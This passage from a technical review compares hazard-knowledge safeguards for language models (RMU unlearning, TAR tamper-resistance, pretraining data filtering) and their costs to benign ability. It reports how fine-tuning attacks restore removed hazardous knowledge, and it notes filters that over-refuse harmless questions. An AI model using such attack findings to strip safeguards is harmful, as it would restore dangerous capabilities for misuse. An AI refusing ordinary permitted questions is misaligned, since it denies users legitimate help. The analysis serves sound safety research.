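With α at 1,200, as for Zephyr, the activations would move only 1/1,201 of the way towards the target, and the model would forget almost nothing. Real passages overlap only partly, so the conflict is milder, but a retain set full of passages similar to the hazardous ones would still counteract the forget loss on the hazardous passages.

Using Wikitext as the retain set largely removes this conflict, but it also removes most of the protection for neighbouring subjects. Few Wikitext passages resemble a virology paper, so the retain loss hardly penalises changes to how the model represents virology. Li and colleagues acknowledge that with this retain set, RMU can't precisely separate the knowledge to remove from the knowledge to keep. They released the subject-specific texts hoping that later methods would use them better.

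Many later experiments kept the general-purpose retain set. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) uses WikiText when unlearning WMDP because WikiText's content is "presumed unrelated to the forget set". That choice makes unlearning easier, but it gives a method no examples of the harmless knowledge most at risk of being lost. Filtering hazardous text out of the data before training also requires separating it from harmless text, although nothing then has to be unlearned.

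The difficulty of drawing this boundary also explains why Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry. They thought WMDP-Chem was useful for measuring hazardous knowledge, but were unsure whether the benefits of unlearning it would outweigh the loss of general ability. They had similar doubts about cybersecurity, where most knowledge serves defenders as well as attackers. They argue that some biology knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, is mainly offensive, and that a model could lose it without much harm to medicine or general biology. They therefore regard WMDP-Bio as the part of the benchmark best suited to unlearning. The virology scores are a reason for caution, because CUT and RMU did not separate the hazardous knowledge from introductory virology, even if the two are separable in principle.

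### Varying the strength setting

Li and colleagues tuned CUT by searching over the layer, the number of training batches (from 10 to 1,000) and α (from 1 to 10,000). They chose an α of 5,000 for Zephyr and 7 for Yi-34B, compared with 1,200 and 350 for RMU.

In a plot of their search on Zephyr, which used the initial releases of WMDP and the method, the method lowered WMDP scores more than its three rivals did at a given level of MMLU accuracy. But the plot used overall MMLU accuracy as its measure of benign ability. Such a sweep can reveal when an intervention starts to damage general ability, but it can miss the point at which virology accuracy collapses, as the averaging example shows.

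Greatly lowering α, the weight on the retain loss, appears to increase the general damage. *GRU* (2025) ran RMU with α at 100 because the default of 1,200 had caused stability problems. The resulting model scored 26% on WMDP-Bio, 31% on WMDP-Cyber and 41% on MMLU, while Li and colleagues' Zephyr, with α at 1,200, scored 31.2%, 28.2% and 57.1%. This is a loose comparison between two teams' implementations, but it suggests that weakening the retain loss twelvefold lowered the hazardous biology score by another five points and the general knowledge score by 16. That is what one would expect near the end of a trade-off curve, where hazardous-knowledge scores are already close to chance and can't fall much further. Adding GRU's own method, which aims to protect retained abilities, raised MMLU to 44%, still far below Li and colleagues' figure.

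Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared methods in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* after searching over the settings of each. On WMDP, they varied α and the learning rate (the size of each training step) for RMU and for MaxEnt, a method that pushes the model's answers on forget data towards uniform guesses, and chose three points along each front. They also trained a model on arithmetic and tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The best RMU setting left 62% accuracy on the retained operations and 6.8% on the forgotten ones. MaxEnt did better on both measures, with 80% and 1.3%. RMU's advantage over its rivals on WMDP therefore does not hold for every task, and in this one the retained skills were closely related to the forgotten ones.

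The learning rate can also serve as a strength setting on its own. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, raised it step by step and asked each model WMDP-Bio questions twice. After a wrong answer, they told the model that it was wrong and asked again. Stronger unlearning lowered accuracy on the second attempt, but the models also became less and less likely to change their answers at all. RMU models were already rigid in this way at their standard setting:

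| Model | Wrong answers changed after correction, before unlearning (%) | After RMU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 97.5 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.8 | 17.6 |

Responding to a correction is a harmless ability, and an ordinary MMLU run can't detect its loss because the model answers each question only once. But these tests used hazardous questions, so they don't show that the models also ignore corrections on harmless subjects.

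The same experiment suggests that first-attempt accuracy overstates the robustness of some of RMU's competitors. Gradient ascent and a related method, NPO, each combined with a term to protect other knowledge, reduced first-attempt accuracy to about 25%. When Pan and Wang ruled out the first, wrong answer and let the model choose among the other three, these models were right between 51% and 67% of the time, well above the 33% expected from guessing. RMU models scored 35% and 37%. A trade-off curve based on first attempts would make the competitors look about as safe as RMU, although they retained much more of the hazardous knowledge.

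### Testing near neighbours separately

A few subject tests measure accuracy at only a few levels of similarity to the forget set. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measure it at many more. They took 584 topics from the WMDP-Bio questions and retrieved the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles for each. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article. With duplicates removed, the benchmark has 352,961 questions, with at least 2,600 at each similarity rank. If the questions were independent, accuracy at a single rank would have a standard error of about one percentage point, compared with about five for a 100-question MMLU subject.

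They define the ripple effect as a function of the distance x from the unlearned topic:

ripple effect at x = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after) over topics at distance x

The result is a curve. For unlearning, it should be high near the target and drop quickly to zero.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All eight reduced accuracy most near the target and less further away. With ELM, a method for erasing a concept, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. With gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set plus ordinary training on the retain set) and TAR, a method designed to resist later fine-tuning, accuracy dropped steeply and stayed low at every distance. Earlier work had scored the same models on MMLU and reported only minimal losses. Each method's curve of accuracy against distance was nearly identical on Mistral-7B,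 Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, which suggests that the spread of damage depends more on the method than on the model. It is therefore worthwhile to study a method's side effects on a small model before applying it to a large one.

The distance measure counts some unrelated topics as near the target. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the third-nearest article is on the anthrax bacterium, but the seventh is about a data leak at a genetic testing company. For Agent Orange, the nearest articles include ones on a food dye and the colour orange. Because of these unrelated topics, the loss measured among near topics probably understates the loss among true neighbours.

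Rinberg and colleagues also found that accuracy fell much more on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics. They conclude that current methods suppress particular phrasings and leave much of the underlying knowledge in place. If so, WMDP scores overstate both how much hazardous knowledge a method removes and how much nearby knowledge it destroys. But RMU doesn't train on the WMDP questions, and it also reduced Zephyr's accuracy to chance on MMLU's virology questions, which come from other sources. The new questions may be easier, since they come from encyclopedia articles rather than research papers. The gap is a good reason to test a topic with more than one set of questions, but weaker evidence that the forgetting was superficial.

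Unlearning personal data has similar side effects. *PrivUn* (2026) reports an experiment on the Enron emails that applied unlearning methods to only 5% of the data meant for removal. In one type of extraction test, recovery fell below 1% both for that 5% and for related data outside it. The forgetting didn't spread along explicit relationships such as who knew whom. *PrivUn* concludes that selective forgetting is fundamentally impossible, but tests of existing methods can't establish that. If the forgetting follows a model's internal representations instead of logical connections, an expert list of adjacent subjects could miss some of the damage.

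Altering harmless questions can also reveal hidden losses. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) tested an RMU model that scored 57.0% on ordinary MMLU. Its score fell to 52.7% when the questions were perturbed with 2-token sequences and to 41.8% with 16-token sequences. Adding random noise during unlearning did not help RMU, but it raised the Adaptive RMU variant's score under 2-token perturbations from 49.3% to 54.7%, while that variant's WMDP score rose by 1.4 points. Pan and Wang observed that RMU models could also write noticeably worse in conversations after someone had mentioned material from the forget set. A virology student is much more likely to trigger such failures than someone asking about history, even with a harmless question.

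Despite these results, recent work still reports losses of harmless ability as a single MMLU figure. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses written rules to decide which questions to refuse. With Qwen3-14B, the system refused at least 94% of the questions in each part of WMDP and 3.3% of MMLU. A simpler filter, which asks a language model whether a question falls within the hazardous domain, refused 28.4% of MMLU. ICCU is clearly more precise, but 3.3% of MMLU's test set is about 465 questions, more than its virology and computer security subjects contain together. A system could therefore refuse every question in both subjects and still have this refusal rate.

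## Safeguards that resist fine-tuning

When a model's weights are published, anyone can download and fine-tune it, which often restores what RMU or refusal training suppressed. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance), a method for building safeguards that survive fine-tuning. They call someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguard a fine-tuning adversary. A model is robust to such an adversary if its score on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, stays low after the attack. TAR made models more robust than earlier methods did, but it also lowered benign ability far more than RMU did, including in subjects unrelated to the restricted one.

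### How TAR works

TAR has two phases. The first installs an ordinary safeguard that need not resist fine-tuning. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used a method they call Random Mapping, which pushes the activations for each token of hazardous text towards a random direction assigned to that token. RMU instead uses one random direction for all tokens.

The second phase trains the model against simulated adversaries. It minimises

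λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated adversary has fine-tuned them. The average is over a set of such adversaries. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is high when the fine-tuned copy has recovered hazardous knowledge. L_retain, the retain loss, is high when the model does badly on harmless text before any attack. Dividing the whole expression by λ_retain gives the general weighted loss with λ = λ_TR / λ_retain. Tamirisa and colleagues kept λ_retain at 1, so λ_TR is the strength setting.

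Each update begins with a simulated adversary that fine-tunes the current model for up to 64 steps. The program computes L_TR at several points during the attack, using hazardous text that the adversary did not train on. It then restores the pre-attack weights and adjusts them to lower both losses. An exact calculation would have to track how a small change in the starting weights alters every later step of the attack, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. TAR ignores this effect. It finds the change that would lower L_TR at the attacked weights and applies it to the starting weights.

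TAR resembles adversarial training of image classifiers, with changes to the weights in place of changes to pixels. But the image version trains against the worst alteration it can find within a fixed limit, ε, while TAR averages over a sample of attacks. A low average doesn't guarantee a low loss under the worst attack, and TAR has no equivalent of ε to define which attacks the safeguard should withstand.

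Tamirisa and colleagues got better results when L_TR maximised entropy than when it was the negative of the adversary's own loss. The negative loss rewards the defender whenever the adversary predicts hazardous text badly, but the model learned to make the adversary's loss very high only for the first few steps, after which it quickly fell. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Its maximum, reached when every token is equally likely, is ln(128,256) = 11.76 for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. With the entropy loss, the simulated adversary eventually made little progress at any step.

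The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain = ordinary language-modelling loss + ‖h_new(x) − h_start(x)‖²

The first part keeps the model good at predicting harmless text x. The second part penalises the distance between h_new(x), the activations of the model in training, and h_start(x), the activations of the model at the end of the first phase. RMU's retain loss uses the same idea.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

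Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with eight billion parameters, once for each hazardous domain. They then attacked the biology model with 26 fine-tuning adversaries and the other two with 24 each, ran every attack three times and averaged the results. They measured benign ability by accuracy on MMLU without the subjects related to the restricted domain. These are the figures in the revised paper of February 2025:

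| Restricted domain | Retained MMLU, undefended (%) | Retained MMLU, TAR (%) | Loss (points) | WMDP, TAR before attacks (%) | WMDP, TAR after attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 68.2 | 56.5 | 11.7 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 60.7 | 7.5 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

The average loss is 10.6 points. In return, hazardous chemistry and cybersecurity scores stayed within a few points of the 25% expected from guessing. Biology rose to 35.2%, about half the undefended model's 70.5%. The chemistry model used a slightly lower λ_TR than the standard 4, so the three rows don't all use the same strength setting.

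An earlier version of the paper compared TAR with RMU under 28 adversaries. After the attacks, RMU averaged 44.6% on WMDP chemistry and 39.9% on WMDP cybersecurity, while TAR averaged 27.6% and 29.5%. The undefended model scored 46.4% in cybersecurity, so fine-tuning had undone most of what RMU achieved there. But RMU scored 67.6% and 66.8% on retained MMLU, a loss of 0.6 and 1.4 points, while TAR scored 57.9% and 55.8%. Neither method was better on both measures. A provider that keeps its weights private has little reason to accept TAR's much larger loss, because outsiders can't fine-tune the model unless the provider lets them.

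In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a separate biology comparison on the same base model and reported the result of the strongest attack on each model, not an average. Under those attacks, WMDP-Bio accuracy rose from 26% to 57% for RMU and from 28% to 36% for TAR.

The difference between an average and a maximum matters because an adversary needs only one attack that works. An average of 35.2% could mean that all 26 attacks reached about 35%, or that 20 reached 28% and the other six reached 59%. In the earlier version of the paper, TAR kept the biology score near chance against nearly all adversaries but failed against a few. Che and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Qi and colleagues, which found that safeguards designed to resist tampering can still be undone.

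Robustness after an attack is also easy to achieve if benign ability doesn't matter. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting a model with noise would make it perfectly resistant to tampering. They got a similar result when they adapted SOPHON, a method designed for small image models, to Llama. The resulting model scored 28.3% on WMDP-Bio after the attacks, better than TAR's 35.2%, but only 27.2% on retained MMLU. It is useless for almost any purpose, but it is still on the Pareto front for biology because no other model in the comparison is as robust.

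### Varying λ_TR

Tamirisa and colleagues trained the biology model at two strength settings. The February 2025 revision also corrects earlier experiments in which the retain data was contaminated with material that did not belong there, and the results of the sweep changed:

| Version | λ_TR | Retained MMLU (%) | WMDP-Bio before attacks (%) | WMDP-Bio after attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 40.8 |
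| Earlier | 4 | 54.9 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| Revised | 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| Revised | 4 | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The caption to the revised table gives the gain in tamper resistance as "nearly 10.0%", but the figures in that table differ by only 4.7 points. The earlier figures differ by 9.5 points, so the caption is probably left over from the earlier version. The correction makes raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 look much less attractive, because the gain in tamper resistance for each point of retained MMLU lost falls from 1.25 points to 0.6.

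Even the revised comparison may not isolate the effect of λ_TR. The model trained at λ_TR = 1 has the same pre-attack scores in both versions, but the model trained at λ_TR = 4 does not, which suggests that the team retrained only the second model. If so, the two revised rows differ in retain data as well as in λ_TR. The set of adversaries also changed, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the difference between versions is due to the contamination.

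Two points can show that a trade-off exists between the settings tested and roughly how steep it is on average, but not its shape, because any two points lie on a straight line. If each score moves in only one direction as λ_TR increases, a model trained at λ_TR = 2 should retain between 54.7% and 62.5% on MMLU and score between 35.2% and 39.9% on WMDP-Bio after the attacks. Within those ranges, it could be the obvious choice (62% and 36%) or pointless (55% and 39%). The two points also don't show what happens at settings below 1 or above 4. Running each attack three times reduces the noise from the attacks but doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the team trained the defended model again.

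Going from no defence to TAR at λ_TR = 1 lowers retained MMLU by 4.8 points and the post-attack score by 30.6 points, or 6.4 points for each MMLU point lost. Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 lowers the post-attack score by a tenth as much per MMLU point lost. This looks like the diminishing returns that TRADES showed at high weights, but the first step includes installing the initial safeguard as well as raising λ_TR from zero.

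Experiments that removed one part of TAR at a time give further points. These figures are from the earlier version, so the problem with the retain data may affect them:

| Biology model | Retained MMLU (%) | WMDP-Bio after attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| No initial safeguard | 62.5 | 46.9 |
| Full TAR, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5 | 40.8 |
| Full TAR, λ_TR = 4 | 54.9 | 31.3 |
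| No activation term in the retain loss | 49.6 | 38.7 |

The initial safeguard alone lowered retained MMLU by 7.6 points, far more than RMU did in the other two domains. Full TAR at λ_TR = 1 is better than this model on both measures, so adding resistance to fine-tuning doesn't always reduce benign ability further. This is probably because the second phase includes more training on harmless text, which repairs some of the damage from the first. A TAR run at λ_TR = 0 would also include this repair, so it wouldn't produce the same model as the initial safeguard alone. These results also suggest that a gentler initial safeguard, such as RMU, might reduce the loss of benign ability under TAR, although Tamirisa and colleagues don't report combining RMU with TAR's second phase.

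The length of the simulated attacks is another strength setting. Tamirisa and colleagues tried 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and longer simulations generally kept a later adversary's loss higher for longer. That comparison covers only the adversary's loss, so it doesn't show whether longer simulations also reduce benign ability more.

### The subjects missing from the retain score

The retain score omits MMLU subjects related to the restricted domain, so the headline figures do not measure loss in adjacent domains. If a safeguard is meant to remove expert biology, a fall in biology scores is partly intended, and including those subjects would count that intended loss as damage. But the safeguard is also most likely to hurt benign users in the omitted subjects. RMU's damage to Zephyr was almost entirely in such subjects, and a score calculated this way would have hidden it.

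The omission matters more for TAR because of how the team chose its biology data. They used a language model to label passages from a large text collection as cellular biology or not. The 7,558 cellular biology passages went into the forget set, along with 54,258 passages from a general biology dataset. The other 42,426, which the team had already filtered for relevance to biology, went into the retain set. Cellular biology is a mostly harmless subject that every biology student learns, so TAR's training pushed the model to lose a lot of ordinary knowledge. The retain set did include a lot of biology outside that category, unlike RMU's Wikitext. This could have protected neighbouring subjects, but we can't tell from the retain score whether it did.

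Adding the omitted subjects back into the mean would help little, because a collapse in a few of 57 subjects barely changes the mean. A separate score for the omitted subjects would be much more informative.

Almost all of the published 12.6-point drop is distant loss, in subjects that the team considered unrelated to biology. When RMU was applied to Zephyr, the 53 MMLU subjects outside its main area of damage lost only about 0.1 points each. The base models differ, but that alone is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

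### Distant losses outside MMLU averages

Economics has little to do with biology or cybersecurity, so it is a useful test of whether a safeguard reduces ability in unrelated subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned TAR models on economics texts and tested them on MMLU's two high-school economics subjects. In the revised paper, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7%. In the earlier version, it rose from 56.7% to 64.2% for the biology model and from 56.8% to 62.2% for the cybersecurity model. WMDP scores in that version stayed at 24.0% for biology and rose by 1.2 points for cybersecurity.

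This is good evidence that a user can adapt a TAR model to a harmless subject without removing the safeguard, but weaker evidence that the loss in distant subjects is reversible. An undefended model might also gain five points from training on economics texts, which would leave the gap between the two models unchanged. To separate recovery from ordinary learning, researchers would have to give the undefended model the same training and compare the final scores. Even if the lost ability can be recovered, each user would have to restore it subject by subject, which most people who download a general-purpose model would not do.

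These safeguards may degrade open conversation much more than multiple-choice answers. Che and colleagues tested eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology knowledge on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, four of which appear in the following table. They divided MT-Bench scores by ten, but the table shows them on the original scale.

| Model | MMLU (%) | AGIEval, a set of exam questions (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
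|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 64 | 41 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 59 | 42 | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 61 | 44 | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 52 | 32 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 54 | 31 | 1.2 |

TAR lost ten points on MMLU, about as much as its developers reported, but its MT-Bench score fell almost to the minimum of 1. Che and colleagues read some of its output and concluded that it struggled to write fluently, so they consider its resistance to fine-tuning unremarkable. The result may understate TAR's performance, because they ran their own TAR training for 200 updates rather than the original 750 and used Wikitext, which contains no conversations, as the retain set. They also tested a TAR model that its developers had released, and the table doesn't specify which model produced the scores. Still, the scores are for the TAR model with the best balance of unlearning and general ability that they found.

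Tamirisa and colleagues measured conversational ability only when they used TAR for another purpose, to make refusals survive fine-tuning. For this they set λ_TR to 0.1 and used a different tamper-resistance loss, which rewards the model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after the attack. They also trained the finished model for another 100 steps on ordinary instructions. MT-Bench fell from 8.1 to 6.3, a serious loss. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the original model. Before any fine-tuning, however, the TAR model was less safe, with 31.4% of attempts succeeding compared with 14.7% for the original. Tamirisa and colleagues say that safety before fine-tuning was not a priority. But if robustness is measured on the model as released, the original model is better on both robustness and conversation, and TAR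 makes the model safer only if someone tampers with it.

### The benign cost of later methods

Researchers have since proposed many other defences, often testing them on different benchmarks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested several under the same conditions. It measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, and benign ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options.

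The published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Of the 27-point drop, 8 points came from answers that didn't follow the requested format and 19 from wrong answers. TAR's highest harmfulness score across all attacks was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. Some of that reduction may come from TAR's lost general ability, because a less able model writes worse harmful answers. StrongREJECT, the harmfulness measure, also judges how specific and convincing an answer is. CRL, a 2025 defence that separates the internal representations of harmful and harmless text, kept MMLU-Pro at about 45%, but its average harmfulness under malicious attacks was 0.85, the same as with no defence.

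Hossain and colleagues also retrained seven defences with the default settings from the original papers, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving benign ability. On Llama models, CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, slightly below random guessing, and average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both chat models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one of the three base models and had no effect on the other two.

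Some of the benign ability that these safeguards lose is due to poorly chosen settings. Hossain and colleagues searched over the settings of Booster and a variant of TAR on three models, and selected those that best resisted a weakened attack. They did not select for benign ability, yet the tuned defences lost less of it than the defaults in five of six cases. Booster's loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 14 points to 8, and the TAR variant's loss on the base version of Llama-3-8B fell from 13 to 7. Resistance to the weakened attack generally improved as well. The default settings were therefore often inside the Pareto front, and a comparison that used them would overstate how much benign ability these methods have to lose. Against a full-strength attack, harmfulness was still 0.82 or higher with every setting, so the tuned defences were still inadequate.

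These tests concern refusal, and a method that removes knowledge could reduce benign ability by a different amount. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) has the related goal of stopping a released model from acquiring a designated ability through later training while preserving its normal usefulness. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters dual-use text out of the pretraining data, so the knowledge does not have to be removed later.

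## Removing hazardous knowledge during pretraining

RMU and TAR both start from a model that already has hazardous knowledge. A developer can instead filter hazardous text out of the data before pretraining, so that the model never learns from it. Pretraining is the longest stage of training, and each filtering strength requires a new model trained from scratch, so researchers rarely test more than a few strengths on a large model.

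### The threshold as a strength setting

Most filters rely on a classifier, a smaller model that gives each document a score for how likely it is to be hazardous. The developer deletes every document that scores above a threshold, so a lower threshold makes a stricter filter. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter deletes, and precision is the share of deleted documents that really are hazardous. Take an invented collection of a million documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous:

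| Threshold | Hazardous documents deleted | Harmless documents deleted | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 11,000 | 90 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 9,800 | 40,000 | 98 | 20 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches 800 more hazardous documents but deletes 29,000 more harmless ones. Most of those harmless documents will be about related subjects, because they look most like the hazardous text. Real classifiers have the same problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites the hazardous biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance*, which has a precision of 44% at a recall of 98%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless.

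Changing the classifier's threshold only selects a point on the trade-off curve. To improve the trade-off itself, a developer needs a classifier that better separates hazardous text from harmless text, or a method that removes less harmless text for each hazardous passage it catches.

### A curve traced by threshold

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, traced curves of this kind at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at several thresholds and pretrained models on what was left. WMDP measured hazardous knowledge, and the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU measured the adjacent domain. They also tested mathematics, code, prose and MMLU as a whole. For multiple-choice tests they used a chance-adjusted score:

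score = (accuracy with filtering − chance) / (accuracy without filtering − chance)

At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the score, the fraction of above-chance accuracy that remains, is 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction. They give an uncertainty of ±0.4 points for each accuracy. If these are independent standard errors, the true reduction could be from about 22% to 44%.

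None of the harmless tests showed a significant drop at this threshold. However, the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance on WMDP, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose. If it was equally weak at harmless chemistry and biology, losing a third of that knowledge would also lower its score by only 2.9 points, which is about the standard error of the difference between two independent results on a 500-question test. The lack of a significant drop is therefore weak evidence that filtering left harmless chemistry and biology intact. Chen and colleagues observed that an overly strict filter mainly damaged these two subjects.

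The scores for prose and code use a different scale. They equal 2 minus the ratio of perplexity with filtering to perplexity without it. A score of 0 therefore means that perplexity has doubled, not that the model is guessing, so a score of 0.9 on prose doesn't represent the same loss as a score of 0.9 on chemistry.

Chen and colleagues also compared three filters. The first was a small language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful text. Adding a list of hazardous names to it made no consistent difference to the curve. Adding a second check by a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made the curve worse, and hazardous knowledge even rose slightly. This was surprising because Claude had been the best classifier on test documents, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.96, against 0.94 for the small model. Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining text differed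 too much from the test documents, which were synthetic. They chose the small model alone based on results from the same benchmarks they use to report its performance, which may make it look slightly better than it is.

### Filtering at a larger scale

The models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter first searches documents for terms such as "pathogen" from a list drawn from the WMDP biology forget set. Documents with two or more of these terms then go to a classifier, which determines whether they are deleted. The classifier stage used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

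The strong filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the term list caught, which is equivalent to setting the classifier's threshold at zero. It removed 8.42% of the documents used in the main phase of training and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase of higher-quality text. The weak filter treated the main phase the same way, but used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents. The two models therefore differ only in their last 50 billion tokens, so they give only two nearby points on the trade-off curve.

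The team measured ability in the adjacent domain with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, and general ability with 53 of the other 55 MMLU subjects. They left virology and medical genetics out of both scores because these subjects overlap with WMDP, although virology is one of the harmless subjects that RMU damaged most.

*Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering had only minor effects on general ability, with no apparent net loss outside biology. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, over ten times more than the post-training defences in the comparison could withstand. The models and attacks differ from those in the TAR experiments, but filtering clearly looks like a better trade-off than TAR for a developer who can afford to pretrain again.

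Filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This weakens the safeguard, but it could also be used to restore benign ability. According to the paper, a provider that keeps its weights private could give trusted users access to a database of dual-use texts. A virologist could then get useful answers from a model that was not trained on the subject.

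### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole document, even if only one paragraph is hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the effect of this by trying to remove medicine while preserving biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing dangerous biology while preserving the rest. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so many documents that passed the filter still exposed the model to some medicine.

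The alternative scores each token in context, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. It then applies either loss masking or removal. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds of the token and document classifiers so that each filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. They measured ability by the model's loss on medical and biology papers, where a higher loss means worse predictions. For the same loss on medicine, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering did. Switching from document to token filtering therefore improves the trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping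 biology knowledge, whereas changing a filter's threshold only gives up some of one for more of the other.

When Rathi and Radford fixed the share of deleted tokens at 20%, more accurate classifiers also generally gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other abilities. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' experience with the best-scoring classifier, but Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on the same kind of web text that they then filtered. A classifier's accuracy is probably a good guide to filtering results only when it is measured on the kind of text to be filtered.

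In models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter token filtering also raised the loss on non-medical text. Rathi and Radford argue that larger models can compensate, because a strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of the harmless text, from which a large enough model can still learn.

Their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. They express the effect on medicine as a compute slowdown:

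slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

The slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The token removal figure is less certain than it looks because it probably relies on extending the unfiltered curve below the smallest model. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size in this training recipe, so the smallest model, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/900 of the largest model's compute. The difference between the two methods is still too large for this uncertainty to change their ranking.

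On multiple-choice tests of 1.8-billion-parameter models, both kinds of filtering reduced scores on two medical exams to about chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities. The main text reports no noticeable degradation outside medicine, but a figure caption mentions the loss in biology. Rathi and Radford counted virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine, so the biology score largely excludes them. They counted public health, epidemiology and psychology as harmless but didn't test them separately, although these subjects may be closer to medicine than most of biology.

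Document filtering also caused a problem that accuracy tests would miss. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions, the document-filtered model refused ordinary instructions almost as often as medical ones. The token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary instructions. The token-removal model also needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as an RMU model to relearn medicine, compared with only 1.5 times as many for the document-filtered model.

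### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

No classifier finds all the hazardous text. Shilov and colleagues propose selective gradient masking (SGTM) as a way to tolerate its mistakes. They reserve a small part of each layer for the subject they want to remove and direct the training on that subject into it:

- On text labelled as hazardous, the whole network makes predictions, but training changes only the reserved weights.
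- On text labelled as harmless, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On unlabelled text, training changes all the weights.

When training ends, Shilov and colleagues set the weights reserved for hazardous knowledge to zero. They hope that unlabelled hazardous text will also mostly change these weights, because the model already processes the subject there. In a test with English and Spanish stories, they tried to remove Spanish but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as if it had been trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled ones.

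An earlier method, *Gradient Routing* (2024), used only 20 labelled tokens, including "DNA", "cell" and "virus", to confine virology knowledge to one part of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting that part and then retraining on virology left the loss 0.182 higher on hazardous biology papers and 0.032 higher on general educational text. The result on general text is weak evidence about ordinary biology, where words like "cell" are common.

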